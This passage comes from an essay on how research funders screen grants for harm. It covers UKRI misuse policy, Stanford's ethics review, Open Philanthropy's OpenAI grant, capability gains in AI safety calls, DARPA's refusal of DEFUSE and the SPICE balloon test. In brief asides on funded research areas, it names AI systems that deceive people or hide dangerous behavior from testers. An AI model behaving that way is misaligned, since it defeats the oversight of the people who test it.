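BBSRC and MRC, now part of UKRI, have since revised the policy. UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* announced that application forms would include a new question from early 2026, and that applicants should consider unintended uses when answering it. The current policy, updated in June 2026, covers accidental release and AI tools as well as deliberate misuse. UKRI may ask for a formal risk assessment, make funding depend on review by a local safety committee, or add conditions to the award.

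Wellcome now has its own *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*, which requires applicants to explain how they have considered safer methods, such as computer models or weakened microbes, and to justify any riskier method they choose. UKRI also expects researchers to consider safer alternatives first. An applicant can dismiss a general question about misuse in a sentence, but a virologist asked why a harmless substitute would not work must give a scientific reason that other virologists can judge.

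### Whether applicants write reassuring text

Critics can object that applicants who want money will describe only small risks and easy remedies. Funders' own forms may encourage this. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that application criteria tend to emphasize public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention negative effects.

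Bernstein and colleagues saw this happen at Stanford. In early statements, applicants often named a problem and then argued that it was unlikely. The ESR then required them to explain what they would do about it, but some still played down the risk. One team developing AI to interpret satellite and other remote images recognized that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance, but argued that the project added little danger because such governments could already collect the data to build their own. The panelists replied that this was an assumption and that naming possible misuse would not prevent it, but they cleared the proposal without requiring an answer.

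The panel could also encourage empty answers by asking applicants to write more. An engineer who had gone through several rounds said the last questions were never going to change the research and that the panel "just wanted us to have a response".

In the European data, experts found more than twice as many issues as applicants did. The largest gaps concerned work outside the EU and environmental, health and safety matters. Buljan and colleagues suggest that applicants may see these as legal paperwork and not as ethics. That sounds more like ignorance than concealment, so the data may support the critics less than it seems. Inexperience was common at Stanford too, where almost none of the researchers interviewed had been through a structured ethics review outside the ESR.

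Some applicants did more than reassure the panel. One engineer's team planned to spend two hours thinking of bad ways to use its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. Another team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. After reading the examples in the ESR's instructions, the team realized that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. It offered to publicize the algorithm's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged it to go further. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI does not report what safeguards the finished algorithm had.

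In these cases, applicants expected someone to read their answers critically, and the panel could delay funding if it was dissatisfied. The original British question relied more on scientific reviewers, who are more likely to accept reassuring answers because they may know the science well but very little about how people misuse research.

### Reported change and observed change

In the survey of seed-grant applicants at Stanford, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, with replies from only 23 of the 35 projects. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Researchers who found the review useless may also have been less likely to reply. If the review influenced none of the 12 missing projects, the share would fall to about 38%.

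The figure from the interviews was lower, with only four of 16 researchers able to name something specific they had changed. Two of those four described the changes as significant. One was an engineer studying how buildings affect well-being. The panel had reacted strongly over privacy, and the engineer's team was considering making privacy its main research question, with buildings as one application. Six other researchers expected the review to shape their work but were too early in it to say how. Five thought the review had changed nothing, and the last was the researcher who had already collected the data.

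The survey and the interviews may not conflict, because a researcher might think harder about a project and feel influenced without changing it. But Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few researchers had chosen the grant program because it included a review. Every respondent was willing to go through the review again, and 73% thought it made public criticism of their project less likely. Avoiding criticism is a good reason for researchers to like the review, so their approval isn't evidence that it made their work safer.

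To see whether a project changed, someone would have to compare the original proposal with what the team later built or published. The panel's files contain written commitments made between those two stages, such as the tutoring team's promise to design for a classroom with a teacher. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for updates in annual grant reports, but neither their study nor the 2024 submission compares finished projects with those promises. A canceled experiment is easier to observe, as when SPICE, a British climate-engineering project, gave up a balloon test.

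Research on AI conferences has the same gap. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not consider whether ethics reviews shape research, and examines what happens to papers with ethics flags when their authors resubmit them. Funders could follow proposals in a similar way, and the European Commission is well placed to do so because its grant agreements record each condition and its deadline. Buljan and colleagues saw only anonymized categories, not the proposals, so they could count the conditions but not find out whether any changed an experiment.

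## Choosing which technologies to advance first: philanthropic funders

Stanford's panel and the European Commission's experts consider one proposal at a time. A philanthropy that funds many fields can also choose which technologies to advance first. If it pays for cleaner indoor air and better masks before new pathogens become easy to build, it reduces the danger without deciding which biology experiments are too risky to fund.

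Supporters can point to three advantages. The funder doesn't have to predict each threat, because an air filter can remove a germ that nobody foresaw. It also doesn't need other funders to cooperate, whereas refusing a dangerous project may achieve little if someone else pays for it. And no scientist loses a grant, so this approach is less likely than a ban to drive people out of a field.

### Bostrom's idea and later versions

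Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, proposed a strategy he called "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially "those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". He reasoned that people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He restated the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

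Bostrom later compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a technology capable of destroying civilization. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about that comparison, adds that one invention can change how dangerous another is. It assumes that humanity would be safe if it discovered every possible technology at once, so the danger comes from discovering them in the wrong order.

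The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people. Under its policy of "differential progress", it wants research to advance the cooperative abilities of AI systems more than it advances abilities that are also useful for deceiving or disempowering others.

The argument for differential development depends on five premises:

1. Some technologies create serious dangers, and others reduce those dangers.
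2. People suffer less harm if the protection arrives before the danger, or soon after it.
3. A funder can change when a technology arrives, even if it can't stop everyone from inventing it.
4. The funder can tell which technologies are protective, at least well enough to choose grants.
5. Work on the protection does not bring the danger forward by as much.

Few people would dispute the first two. Whether a funder can change the timing depends on its size compared with the field. A few million dollars could transform a subject with ten researchers but would hardly matter in one where companies spend billions. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* questions whether funders can recognize protective technologies, because people may not know how risky a technology is until they have invented it. A funder can partly avoid that problem by choosing protections that work against many threats.

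### When protection and danger advance together

The last premise is the most open to challenge, because the same advance is often both protective and dangerous. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year *D* and the protection against it in a later year *P*, leaving people exposed for *P* − *D* years. If a grant brings the protection forward by *a* years but also the danger by *b* years, it shortens the exposure by *a* − *b* years.

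For example, if the danger is 10 years away and the protection 15, people will be exposed for 5 years. A grant that brings the protection forward by 3 years and the danger by 1 cuts the exposure to 3 years. If the grant brings both forward by 3 years, people are still exposed for 5 years, and they have less time to prepare in other ways. If it mainly speeds up the danger, it does harm even though it was meant to protect people.

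The Cooperative AI Foundation recognizes this problem in its own field. An AI system that understands other agents well can cooperate with them better, but it can also deceive and manipulate them better. Similarly, a system that can bind itself to keep a fair agreement may be able to bind itself to carry out a threat. The foundation therefore looks for research that would improve cooperation more than it would improve these harmful capabilities. This is sensible, but a reviewer would have to estimate both effects from a proposal.

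One of the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants shows how hard that could be. The foundation gave 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University for a project on the concepts and measurement of coercive abilities in AI. A good measure could help developers notice that a system is becoming dangerous, but it would also let a developer who wanted a coercive system check their progress.

The objection is much weaker for some physical protections. A better mask barely helps anyone design a virus, so *b* is close to zero. Differential development therefore suits a funder that can find such protections. It is less reliable in AI research, where understanding a system better often helps people both control and improve it.

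### Paying for protection in practice

Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker that called itself Open Philanthropy until 2025, works on biology and AI. In the spring of 2026 it sought projects to prevent engineered biological threats or improve the response to them. In its announcement, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, it warned that AI could make it easier for people to pursue new biological weapons. *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* lists clean air, protective equipment, and safeguards on AI and biotechnology among the areas it would fund.

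These areas require different amounts of foresight. Clean air helps against most airborne diseases, natural or engineered, so the funder can support it without knowing which disease will come. To design a safeguard for a biotechnology tool, however, someone has to work out how a criminal might use the tool, and that analysis could be dangerous if it leaked. A funder that puts protection first will therefore still need to screen some of its protective projects.

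The grantmaker can also steer its money by limiting what a call covers. Another Coefficient Giving call in 2026 offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) says the call was not for developing new AI tools or models. This exclusion keeps the money away from AI development, but it defines the call's subject and doesn't imply that health tools are dangerous.

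A funder can only choose among projects that exist. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving's staff estimated that most activities that would improve the outcome of very powerful AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. The gaps they listed include software to protect AI companies' work from theft. Dangerous technologies with commercial uses don't lack founders, so a funder that wants protective technologies to arrive first may have to recruit founders as well as fund them.

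### The OpenAI grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy's best-known AI grant went to OpenAI, a laboratory that was trying to make AI more capable. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, founded in 2015 to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. But Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged in its published explanation of the grant that most of the laboratory's work was on advancing the state of the art.

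The grantmaker expected to do good mainly by influencing OpenAI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the company's safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week. He would encourage alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and press for careful study of future policy problems.

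Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for spending so much:

- If AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.
- Nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so a close relationship with a leading laboratory would be more useful than a bet on one line of research.
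- Support from such a laboratory would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who did it.
- OpenAI had other large sources of money, so it would not depend too heavily on one donor.

The first forecast was accurate, since OpenAI became one of the most important AI companies. The grant's effect on it therefore matters more, whether that effect was good or bad.

In explaining its $30 million grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy said it saw dangers in both the misuse of AI and its unintended consequences. It also disclosed that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. But it did not discuss whether funding a leading laboratory would speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe. It said that it expected continued progress in AI to be good for society overall, and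 that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Disclosure let readers take these ties into account, but it did not transfer the decision to someone without such ties.

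Criticism began within weeks. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, the laboratory must be getting something else from the deal, which he thought was an endorsement from a respected funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later that year, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant one-eighth the size of OpenAI's, $3.75 million over three years, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied AI safety (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

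Later critics mainly argued that OpenAI had sped up AI progress and increased excitement about AI, and that Open Philanthropy had helped. Karnofsky himself later told an interviewer that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it gives people less time to prepare.

Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife, Cari Tuna, is Open Philanthropy's main donor, defended the grant in an online discussion. He thought it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. Without it, he thought, the laboratory would most likely have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit company sooner than it did in 2019, and other early donors might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI down, and he doubted that it had sped AI up. Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive, had presented the grant as a friendly invitation rather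 than something the laboratory needed.

A critic of the grant only has to believe that OpenAI would otherwise have had less money for experiments or accepted worse terms, not that it would have failed. Suppose each large experiment cost $1 million and had a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. Thirty extra experiments would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. But if other donors would have supplied the same $30 million, the grant added no experiments. Moskovitz, who had served on the board of another AI laboratory, thought this kind of model poorly described how such laboratories raise money, because investors in that laboratory had responded to a good story and smaller milestones.

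His account makes it less likely that the grant sped up AI by much, although he was defending a grant made with his own money. It doesn't establish that the grant made AI safer. He said that Karnofsky had made room on the board for concerns about safety and governance and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure what else he could legally share, and he added that it is hard to show what any one board member changed. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask, when reviewing the grant, whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but outsiders still have no good answer to that question.

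The influence also turned out to be temporary. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, a rival company. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and Toner left the board. Some critics consider the loss of the seat a worse mistake than the grant. A funder that pays a laboratory in return for influence takes a risk that a funder of masks does not, because it may lose its say in how the laboratory uses what the money helped it learn.

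### What philanthropies say about harmful grants

The ARM Fund, which grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund and pays for work to reduce risks from AI, has one of the firmest published policies. The fund's *Our grantmaking process* warns that a bad grant can do active harm, whereas investors in a failed start-up usually lose only their money. The fund tries to screen out applications that are likely enough to do serious damage. It is particularly worried about work that could significantly speed up AI progress, and it also worries about "safety-washing", which means making dangerous AI look safe.

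Under this policy, the fund can refuse a project because of its potential harm even if the project has real benefits. An investigator assesses each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost. The fund does not define how much faster counts as "significantly" faster or what probability is high enough, so applicants can't easily predict the result. No known list shows which applications the ARM Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund declined for this reason.

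Coefficient Giving has published a more detailed account of how it weighed the danger in one of its programs. In a call that closed in February 2026, it offered about $8 million to $10 million for AI tools that make forecasts or support sound reasoning. In its *Request for Proposals*, the funder said it had "seriously considered" whether such projects might accidentally accelerate AI capabilities. For example, a project could produce useful training data, or a new test could encourage companies to compete for higher scores.

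The funder decided that the program was more likely to do good than harm because the sums were modest, most projects would apply existing models rather than fundamentally improve them, and the tools could lead AI systems to express uncertainty more honestly. It also reshaped the whole program before any applicant had written a proposal, limiting the scope to avoid encouraging abilities that could help AI systems act independently or deceive people.

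A weakness in the funder's reasoning is that predicting events well would help an AI system plan almost anything. The funder hoped for AI forecasters that would match or exceed human performance, and it was interested in large sets of questions for training them. The modest budget is a better defense, since AI companies had far more to spend on the same problem. Coefficient Giving announced later in February 2026 that it was closing its forecasting fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. It did not link that decision to harm, so the closure is not an example of screening.

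*Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists "project risks" among the criteria for AI policy grants, along with others such as the applicant's record and judgment. Coefficient Giving therefore weighs a project's risks against its other qualities. It also excludes policy work with little relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, but that exclusion is about importance, and a harmless project could fail it.

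### Capability gains in AI safety calls

Funders of AI safety research face the problem of shared advances because one project can make AI systems both safer and more capable. For example, a team that finds out why a system makes mistakes may help its developer prevent dangerous errors and sell a better product.

In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across the sciences, issued *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for research on AI that stays safe in unfamiliar conditions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, were partners. NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. It also excluded work on AI systems that did not also focus on safety.

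Suppose one team wants to make a self-driving car's vision more accurate and argues that this will reduce crashes. Its proposal is out of scope under NSF's rule. Another team wants to build a monitor that detects when the car's vision has become unreliable and stops the car. That proposal could qualify, even if the monitor let companies put more powerful driving systems on the road sooner. NSF's rule prevents applicants from relabeling capabilities research as safety research, but it doesn't require them to show that their safety research won't also advance capabilities.

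NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the program, and NSF later announced awards worth $10.9 million. It isn't clear how many proposals the rule on performance excluded.

The Cooperative AI Foundation asks about harm more directly. Its *Assessment Criteria* lists five items, including whether a project might have harmful consequences, "such as contributing to development of more dangerous systems". Reviewers also consider whether the applicants would manage those risks properly. A danger therefore counts against a proposal, but good safeguards or a large benefit could outweigh it.

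The Cooperative AI Foundation also prefers work that would not happen soon without its money. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), it told applicants that it was unlikely to fund research with commercially valuable results, because such research can usually attract other money. This probably excludes much capabilities research, since companies want more capable products. A funder still needs the separate question about risk, because a dangerous project that nobody else would pay for would meet this preference. Such a project is also the kind that a refusal would be most likely to stop.

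A larger call that the foundation issued in 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency, omits that question. The partners offered $10 million for research on the dangers of many AI agents interacting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations for judging proposals, including scientific quality, cost and whether companies are unlikely to solve the problem themselves, but none is about capability gains or harm. The last consideration allows each funder to add its own, so the foundation could still apply its usual criteria to projects it pays for.

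Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research had a budget of about $40 million over five months. The funder prioritized applications in 21 research areas, such as testing whether models can hide dangerous behavior. It set no test for capability gains, but choosing the areas in advance helps screen out some work that would mainly advance capabilities, because few people would study hidden misbehavior just to make a more profitable model. However, one area covered methods for training a model that is weak without written reasoning and much stronger with it. Such a model might be easier to supervise, but the methods might also help someone build a more capable one.

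| Funder and program | Treatment of capability gains | Ground for refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| ARM Fund | Screens out a high enough risk of serious damage, especially from faster AI progress | Yes, above an unstated level |
| NSF, 2023 | Excludes projects whose safety benefit comes mainly from better ordinary performance | Partly |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, its own grants | Weighs harm as one of five criteria | Possibly |
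| Coefficient Giving, forecasting, closed 2026 | Considered the danger for the whole program and narrowed its scope | Only through the scope |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety, 2025 | Chose research areas, with no separate test | No stated ground |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 | Eight considerations, none about harm | No stated ground |

A stricter test that ruled out every project with some capability gain would exclude much useful safety work, because researchers often need capable models to study dangerous behavior. A funder could instead ask applicants who could use the results to build a stronger system, and whether a different design would give the same safety benefit with less of that effect. British funders already ask virologists a similar question about safer methods. Coefficient Giving may be able to add such a question to a future call for proposals. MATS's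 *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for people who want to train with the grantmaker's staff, mentions helping to write one.

### Whether private funders answer to anyone

Critics object that a few wealthy donors should not decide which technologies the world gets first. Moskovitz and Tuna are Open Philanthropy's main funders, and Moskovitz also sits on its board, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Voters can't remove him, and although a foundation must obey tax law, no public auditor checks whether its grants were wise. By contrast, federal auditors examined how NIH handled dangerous pathogen research, Congress questioned its officials, and a lawsuit forced it to release emails.

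In January 2023 Moskovitz described some existing checks on Open Philanthropy. He wrote that its program officers are experts who also consult outside experts, and that people on a public forum regularly and harshly criticize its decisions, which influences later ones. The OpenAI grant is a fair test of these checks. Because Open Philanthropy published its reasons and its staff's personal ties, critics could argue about both within weeks. By contrast, the US health department did not publish the names of the P3CO panel's members. But Open Philanthropy's critics could not compel it to disclose what it had achieved with its seat on OpenAI's board, and they still don't know.

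Donors also have their own interests. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that since about mid-2023 Moskovitz's concern for his reputation had limited what Open Philanthropy would fund, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. In his view, a grant's risk to reputation now had to be obviously low, not merely low. Open Philanthropy responded in writing but declined to join a recorded discussion of his claims. If he is right, the donor does respond to public opinion, but that is a poor screen for harm because a harmless project can embarrass a donor and a dangerous one may attract no attention until it succeeds.

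The NSF program offers a partial remedy. NSF ran the review and made every award decision. Its philanthropic partners could observe the process and read the proposals and anonymous reviews, but their employees could not take part in any application. Applicants received the reviewers' comments and an explanation of the decision. Donors who accept such terms can still choose the subject and help write the rules on scope, but they give up the power to pick projects. They also give up some speed. NSF aimed to answer applicants within six months, while Open Philanthropy aimed to decide on technical safety grants within about two months of a full proposal.

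## Whether screens have changed decisions: the DEFUSE proposal and the SPICE balloon

A funder can ask about harm and still fund the same projects. The P3CO panel reviewed only four projects in seven years, and Stanford's panel eventually supported every proposal from its first year, so skeptics reasonably doubt that screens change much. Two other cases are documented well enough to test that doubt. In 2018 DARPA declined DEFUSE, a proposal from EcoHealth Alliance for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2011 British research funders held back money for a balloon test planned by SPICE, a project on cooling the climate. Commentators have said that worries about harm stopped both the proposal and the test.

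### How DARPA chose among the PREEMPT proposals

EcoHealth submitted DEFUSE to PREEMPT, a DARPA program on animal viruses that might spread to people. Jim Gimlett, the physicist who designed and managed PREEMPT, thought governments were relying on luck, waiting for a virus to jump to people and then rushing to contain it. In *Interview of Jim Gimlett* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, 2024), he explained the program and its selection process to congressional staff. He mainly wanted teams to sample animals and estimate how likely their viruses were to infect people. He also asked for ways to stop a virus while it was still in animals, which teams were to test only in closed, controlled conditions.

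DARPA issued the call in January 2018. Abstracts were due on February 13 and full proposals on March 27, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. Gimlett recalled receiving at least 40 abstracts and about 30 full proposals. He encouraged EcoHealth to submit a full proposal because it had staff, bat caves and stored samples in a region where animal viruses often reach people.

Usually three reviewers read each full proposal, and Gimlett read them all. Two of the three were typically DARPA program managers, and the third might come from another agency, such as NIH. They applied DARPA's usual three criteria of merit, mission and cost. Gimlett then classed each proposal as recommended, selectable but not recommended, or not selectable. His office director and DARPA's leaders made the final decisions, and Gimlett thought they funded five.

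Gimlett had asked about harm in the call itself, although none of the three criteria tested for it. While preparing the call, he had read the federal rules on dangerous pathogen research and found that each covered only certain viruses. He therefore required every team, whatever virus it studied, to submit a safety and communication plan explaining how it would slow or stop its work if it came across something dangerous. He also didn't want a team to accidentally create a more contagious virus and publish its genetic sequence in a journal the next day.

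His requirement covered both accident and misuse, but it had no separate score, so a reviewer could treat a missing plan as a fatal flaw, one technical weakness among several, or something to fix before signing a contract. This later made it hard to tell how much the missing plan had mattered.

Applicants could not revise their proposals after the deadline. Gimlett was fairly certain that DARPA had stressed the plan in its comments on abstracts, but the agency gave no more feedback once a full proposal arrived. EcoHealth's abstract had not mentioned engineering viruses, and Gimlett was surprised to find this in the full proposal. By then he could not ask for a plan or suggest a safer design, as Stanford's panel could have done.

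### Gimlett's letter and his testimony

EcoHealth asked for $14,209,245 over two phases, according to *Rejection of DEFUSE Project Proposal*, DRASTIC's summary of DARPA's reasons. DRASTIC is a group of internet researchers who published the proposal in 2021 and strongly criticized it. According to its summary, the reviewers praised the team's experience, its access to the caves and its earlier maps of places where viruses might spread to people. Two of the three reviewers rated the proposal selectable.

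Gimlett explained the rejection in a letter, which the Defense Department later released after a records request. He wrote that, among other weaknesses, EcoHealth had not discussed regulatory, ethical, legal or social issues, and that its proposed vaccines for bats might not protect against the many coronaviruses in the caves. He gave these weaknesses as his reasons for not currently recommending funding, but added that DARPA might fund several parts of the proposal if more money became available.

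He turned to gain-of-function research and DURC only after giving this decision. He acknowledged that EcoHealth had discussed some risks to public health and animal safety, but said it had not assessed the risks of these two kinds of research. He wrote that if DARPA selected the proposal, the contract should include a DURC plan with responsible arrangements for communication.

Taken literally, Gimlett's wording means that the missing ELSI discussion was a reason to refuse funding, while the missing DURC plan was something to fix if DARPA later funded the work. DRASTIC's summary obscures this difference by putting gain-of-function and DURC in the first three of the nine weaknesses it lists. A reader who relied on it would think Gimlett rejected the proposal mainly for those reasons.

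In his testimony six years later, Gimlett gave three main reasons for the refusal:

1. EcoHealth had not discussed regulatory or ELSI issues.
2. It had not justified the engineering work. He could not see how the results would help estimate the risk of natural spread, which was the purpose of PREEMPT.
3. It had refused to address gain-of-function research, on the ground that no federal rule covered the work.

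Gimlett agreed that the work fell outside the federal rules as written, much as NIH had concluded about EcoHealth's other grant. He had still wanted a gain-of-function or DURC plan, and said he would have wanted one even if the team had tested only natural viruses. When a staff member asked whether the lack of a plan had affected the decision, he said it had.

Two of Gimlett's explanations help reconcile the letter with the testimony. He said that DARPA tries to phrase rejections positively so that good teams will apply again, which means the letter may understate his objections. He also said that rating a proposal selectable allowed his superiors to overrule him and fund part of it, which explains why he set a condition for a project he was turning down.

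But he was testifying after a pandemic had made the proposal notorious, to an inquiry whose leaders were highly critical of EcoHealth. He could easily have remembered the missing plan as more important than it had seemed in 2018. Still, he did not just tell the inquiry what EcoHealth's critics wanted to hear. He accepted EcoHealth's reading of the federal rules and said there might have been good scientific reasons for the engineering work, although the proposal did not explain them.

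### What the applicants say DARPA told them

Peter Daszak, who led EcoHealth, says DARPA rejected the DEFUSE proposal because of its cost. In The Intercept's *Peter Daszak Answers Critics and Defends Coronavirus Research* (2022), he said DARPA told him in a follow-up conversation that it could not afford the amount. He said officials never mentioned safety or gain-of-function research, encouraged him to resubmit, and spent months discussing which parts they might fund. He also said he had never seen the rejection letter and did not know whether it was real.

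Gimlett testified that DARPA had formally sent the letter. He did not remember his call with Daszak, but he usually covered the letter's main points on such calls, so he thought the missing plan would certainly have come up. A dated note of the call could show who was right. Without one, each man's account rests on memory or habits, and Daszak had an obvious interest in denying that DARPA had found his proposal dangerous.

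Lack of money and concern about harm could both have contributed to DARPA's rejection of DEFUSE. Gimlett wrote that DARPA might support parts of the proposal if it had more money, and he told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic that the engineering work was very costly. DARPA had to turn down about 25 of the 30 proposals. It could truthfully have told many of those applicants that it lacked the money to fund them, but that would not explain why it preferred to fund five others.

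Ralph Baric, a University of North Carolina virologist who would have done some of the engineering, gave a third explanation in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Transcribed Interview of Dr. Ralph Baric* (2026). He said the team was told that DARPA mainly objected to treating bats in their caves, because it wanted such tests in a more controlled setting. He never saw the letter either. His account fits Gimlett's description of PREEMPT, but DRASTIC's summary doesn't confirm it. The closest weakness DRASTIC lists is that EcoHealth had not clearly explained how it would use and test its methods in the wild, which is not an objection to working in caves.

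Baric also argued that DARPA had invited the work it then criticized. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked what allows a virus to jump between species, in such detail that he thought only gain-of-function experiments could provide the answer. Gimlett said he had meant to study natural spread and had not expected dual-use problems. If Baric is right, DARPA could have avoided the problem more easily by asking a narrower question than by demanding a safety plan from every applicant.

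The Wuhan Institute of Virology's part in the proposal probably doesn't explain the refusal. Gimlett had asked his superiors whether a Chinese partner was acceptable, and they had said yes. He didn't recall any reviewer objecting. When staff showed him comments in which Daszak had planned to play down the Chinese role, he said that knowing about them at the time probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

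### How much the missing plan explains

The missing plan counted against DEFUSE, but the evidence doesn't show that it decided the outcome. Gimlett's testimony is the best evidence that it mattered. But in his letter he gave other reasons for refusing the money, and he has never said he would have recommended the proposal if EcoHealth had included a plan.

If DARPA funded 5 of about 30 proposals, an average one had roughly a 1 in 6 chance. If a good plan had raised DEFUSE's chance from zero to that average, DARPA would still have rejected it five times out of six. DEFUSE may have been better than average, since DARPA encouraged the abstract and two reviewers rated the full proposal selectable. But even if a good plan had raised its chance to 1 in 2, DARPA would still have rejected it half the time.

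Letting EcoHealth revise its proposal would have produced better evidence of whether the missing plan caused the rejection. EcoHealth could probably have written one in a few weeks. If DARPA had then funded the project, the lack of a plan would clearly have been the obstacle, whereas a second refusal would have meant that some other weakness must have been enough for DARPA to reject it.

The later talks about funding parts of the project could also have revealed officials' motives. An offer to pay for collecting samples but not for engineering viruses would suggest that officials were trying to remove the danger, although they might also have been trying to save money. Daszak did not tell The Intercept which parts they had discussed, and the talks led to no funding. Jessica Appler, a Defense Department official, investigated a Marine officer's complaint that DARPA had concealed its funding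 of the project, and found in her *Hotline Completion Report* (2022) that DARPA had never funded it. Daszak also testified, in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *A Hearing with the President of EcoHealth Alliance Dr. Peter Daszak* (2024), that nobody had carried out the work. This evidence does not settle where COVID-19 came from, which is a separate question from why DARPA refused the money.

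Any effect the plan had came from Gimlett's own requirement, because he and EcoHealth agreed that the federal rules did not cover the work. DEFUSE is therefore some evidence for leaving program managers free to ask about dangers that the rules omit. But whether anyone asks then depends heavily on the manager. Gimlett was near the end of his term in 2018 and soon handed PREEMPT to someone else, who might not have thought to ask.

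### The SPICE balloon and its stage gate

The SPICE case is clearer because the funders kept the question of harm separate from the decision to fund the science. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) began in 2010 as a three-and-a-half-year project to find out whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. The British government funded it through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two other public research councils.

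Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also wanted to raise a balloon one kilometer into the air and pump water up to it through a hose. The Mail & Guardian reported that the first test would have used 150 liters of water, about a bathtub's worth. Engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved so they could judge whether a 20-kilometer hose might one day carry particles to the stratosphere.

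The water posed almost no danger. Opponents worried more about what might follow a successful test. If cooling the planet with particles began to look practical, governments might feel less pressure to cut emissions, or one country might try it without the consent of others. A check on the balloon's safety would miss these wider social effects.

The funders followed the advice of the scientists who reviewed the proposal and held back money for the test until the project passed a stage gate, a review that a project must pass before starting its next part. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the funders had decided on the gate when they set up SPICE, so it was not a response to later protests.

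The panel had five members: an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from a civil society group, according to a presentation posted by the National Academies. It met in June 2011 and judged the test against five criteria:

| What the team had to show | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|
| It had identified the risks and would keep them acceptable | Met |
| The test would comply with regulations | Met |
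| It would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed |
| It had described possible uses and effects of the technology and would keep reviewing them | More work needed |
| It had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought | More work needed |

An ordinary safety review would have covered only the first two criteria and approved the balloon flight. The team fell short on the criteria about what the research might lead to and what other people thought of it.

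In September 2011 the funders postponed the test so that the team could do more work on these points. Environmental groups were campaigning against the test by then, and their pressure may have made the funders more willing to delay. But the panel had reached its verdict three months earlier, and the funders already had the power to withhold the money. The wider public was not clearly opposed either. At workshops on the project, almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, although very few were comfortable with the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere.

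### The patent dispute and the cancellation

In May 2012 Matthew Watson, the University of Bristol scientist who led SPICE, announced that the team had canceled the balloon test. The rest of the project continued.

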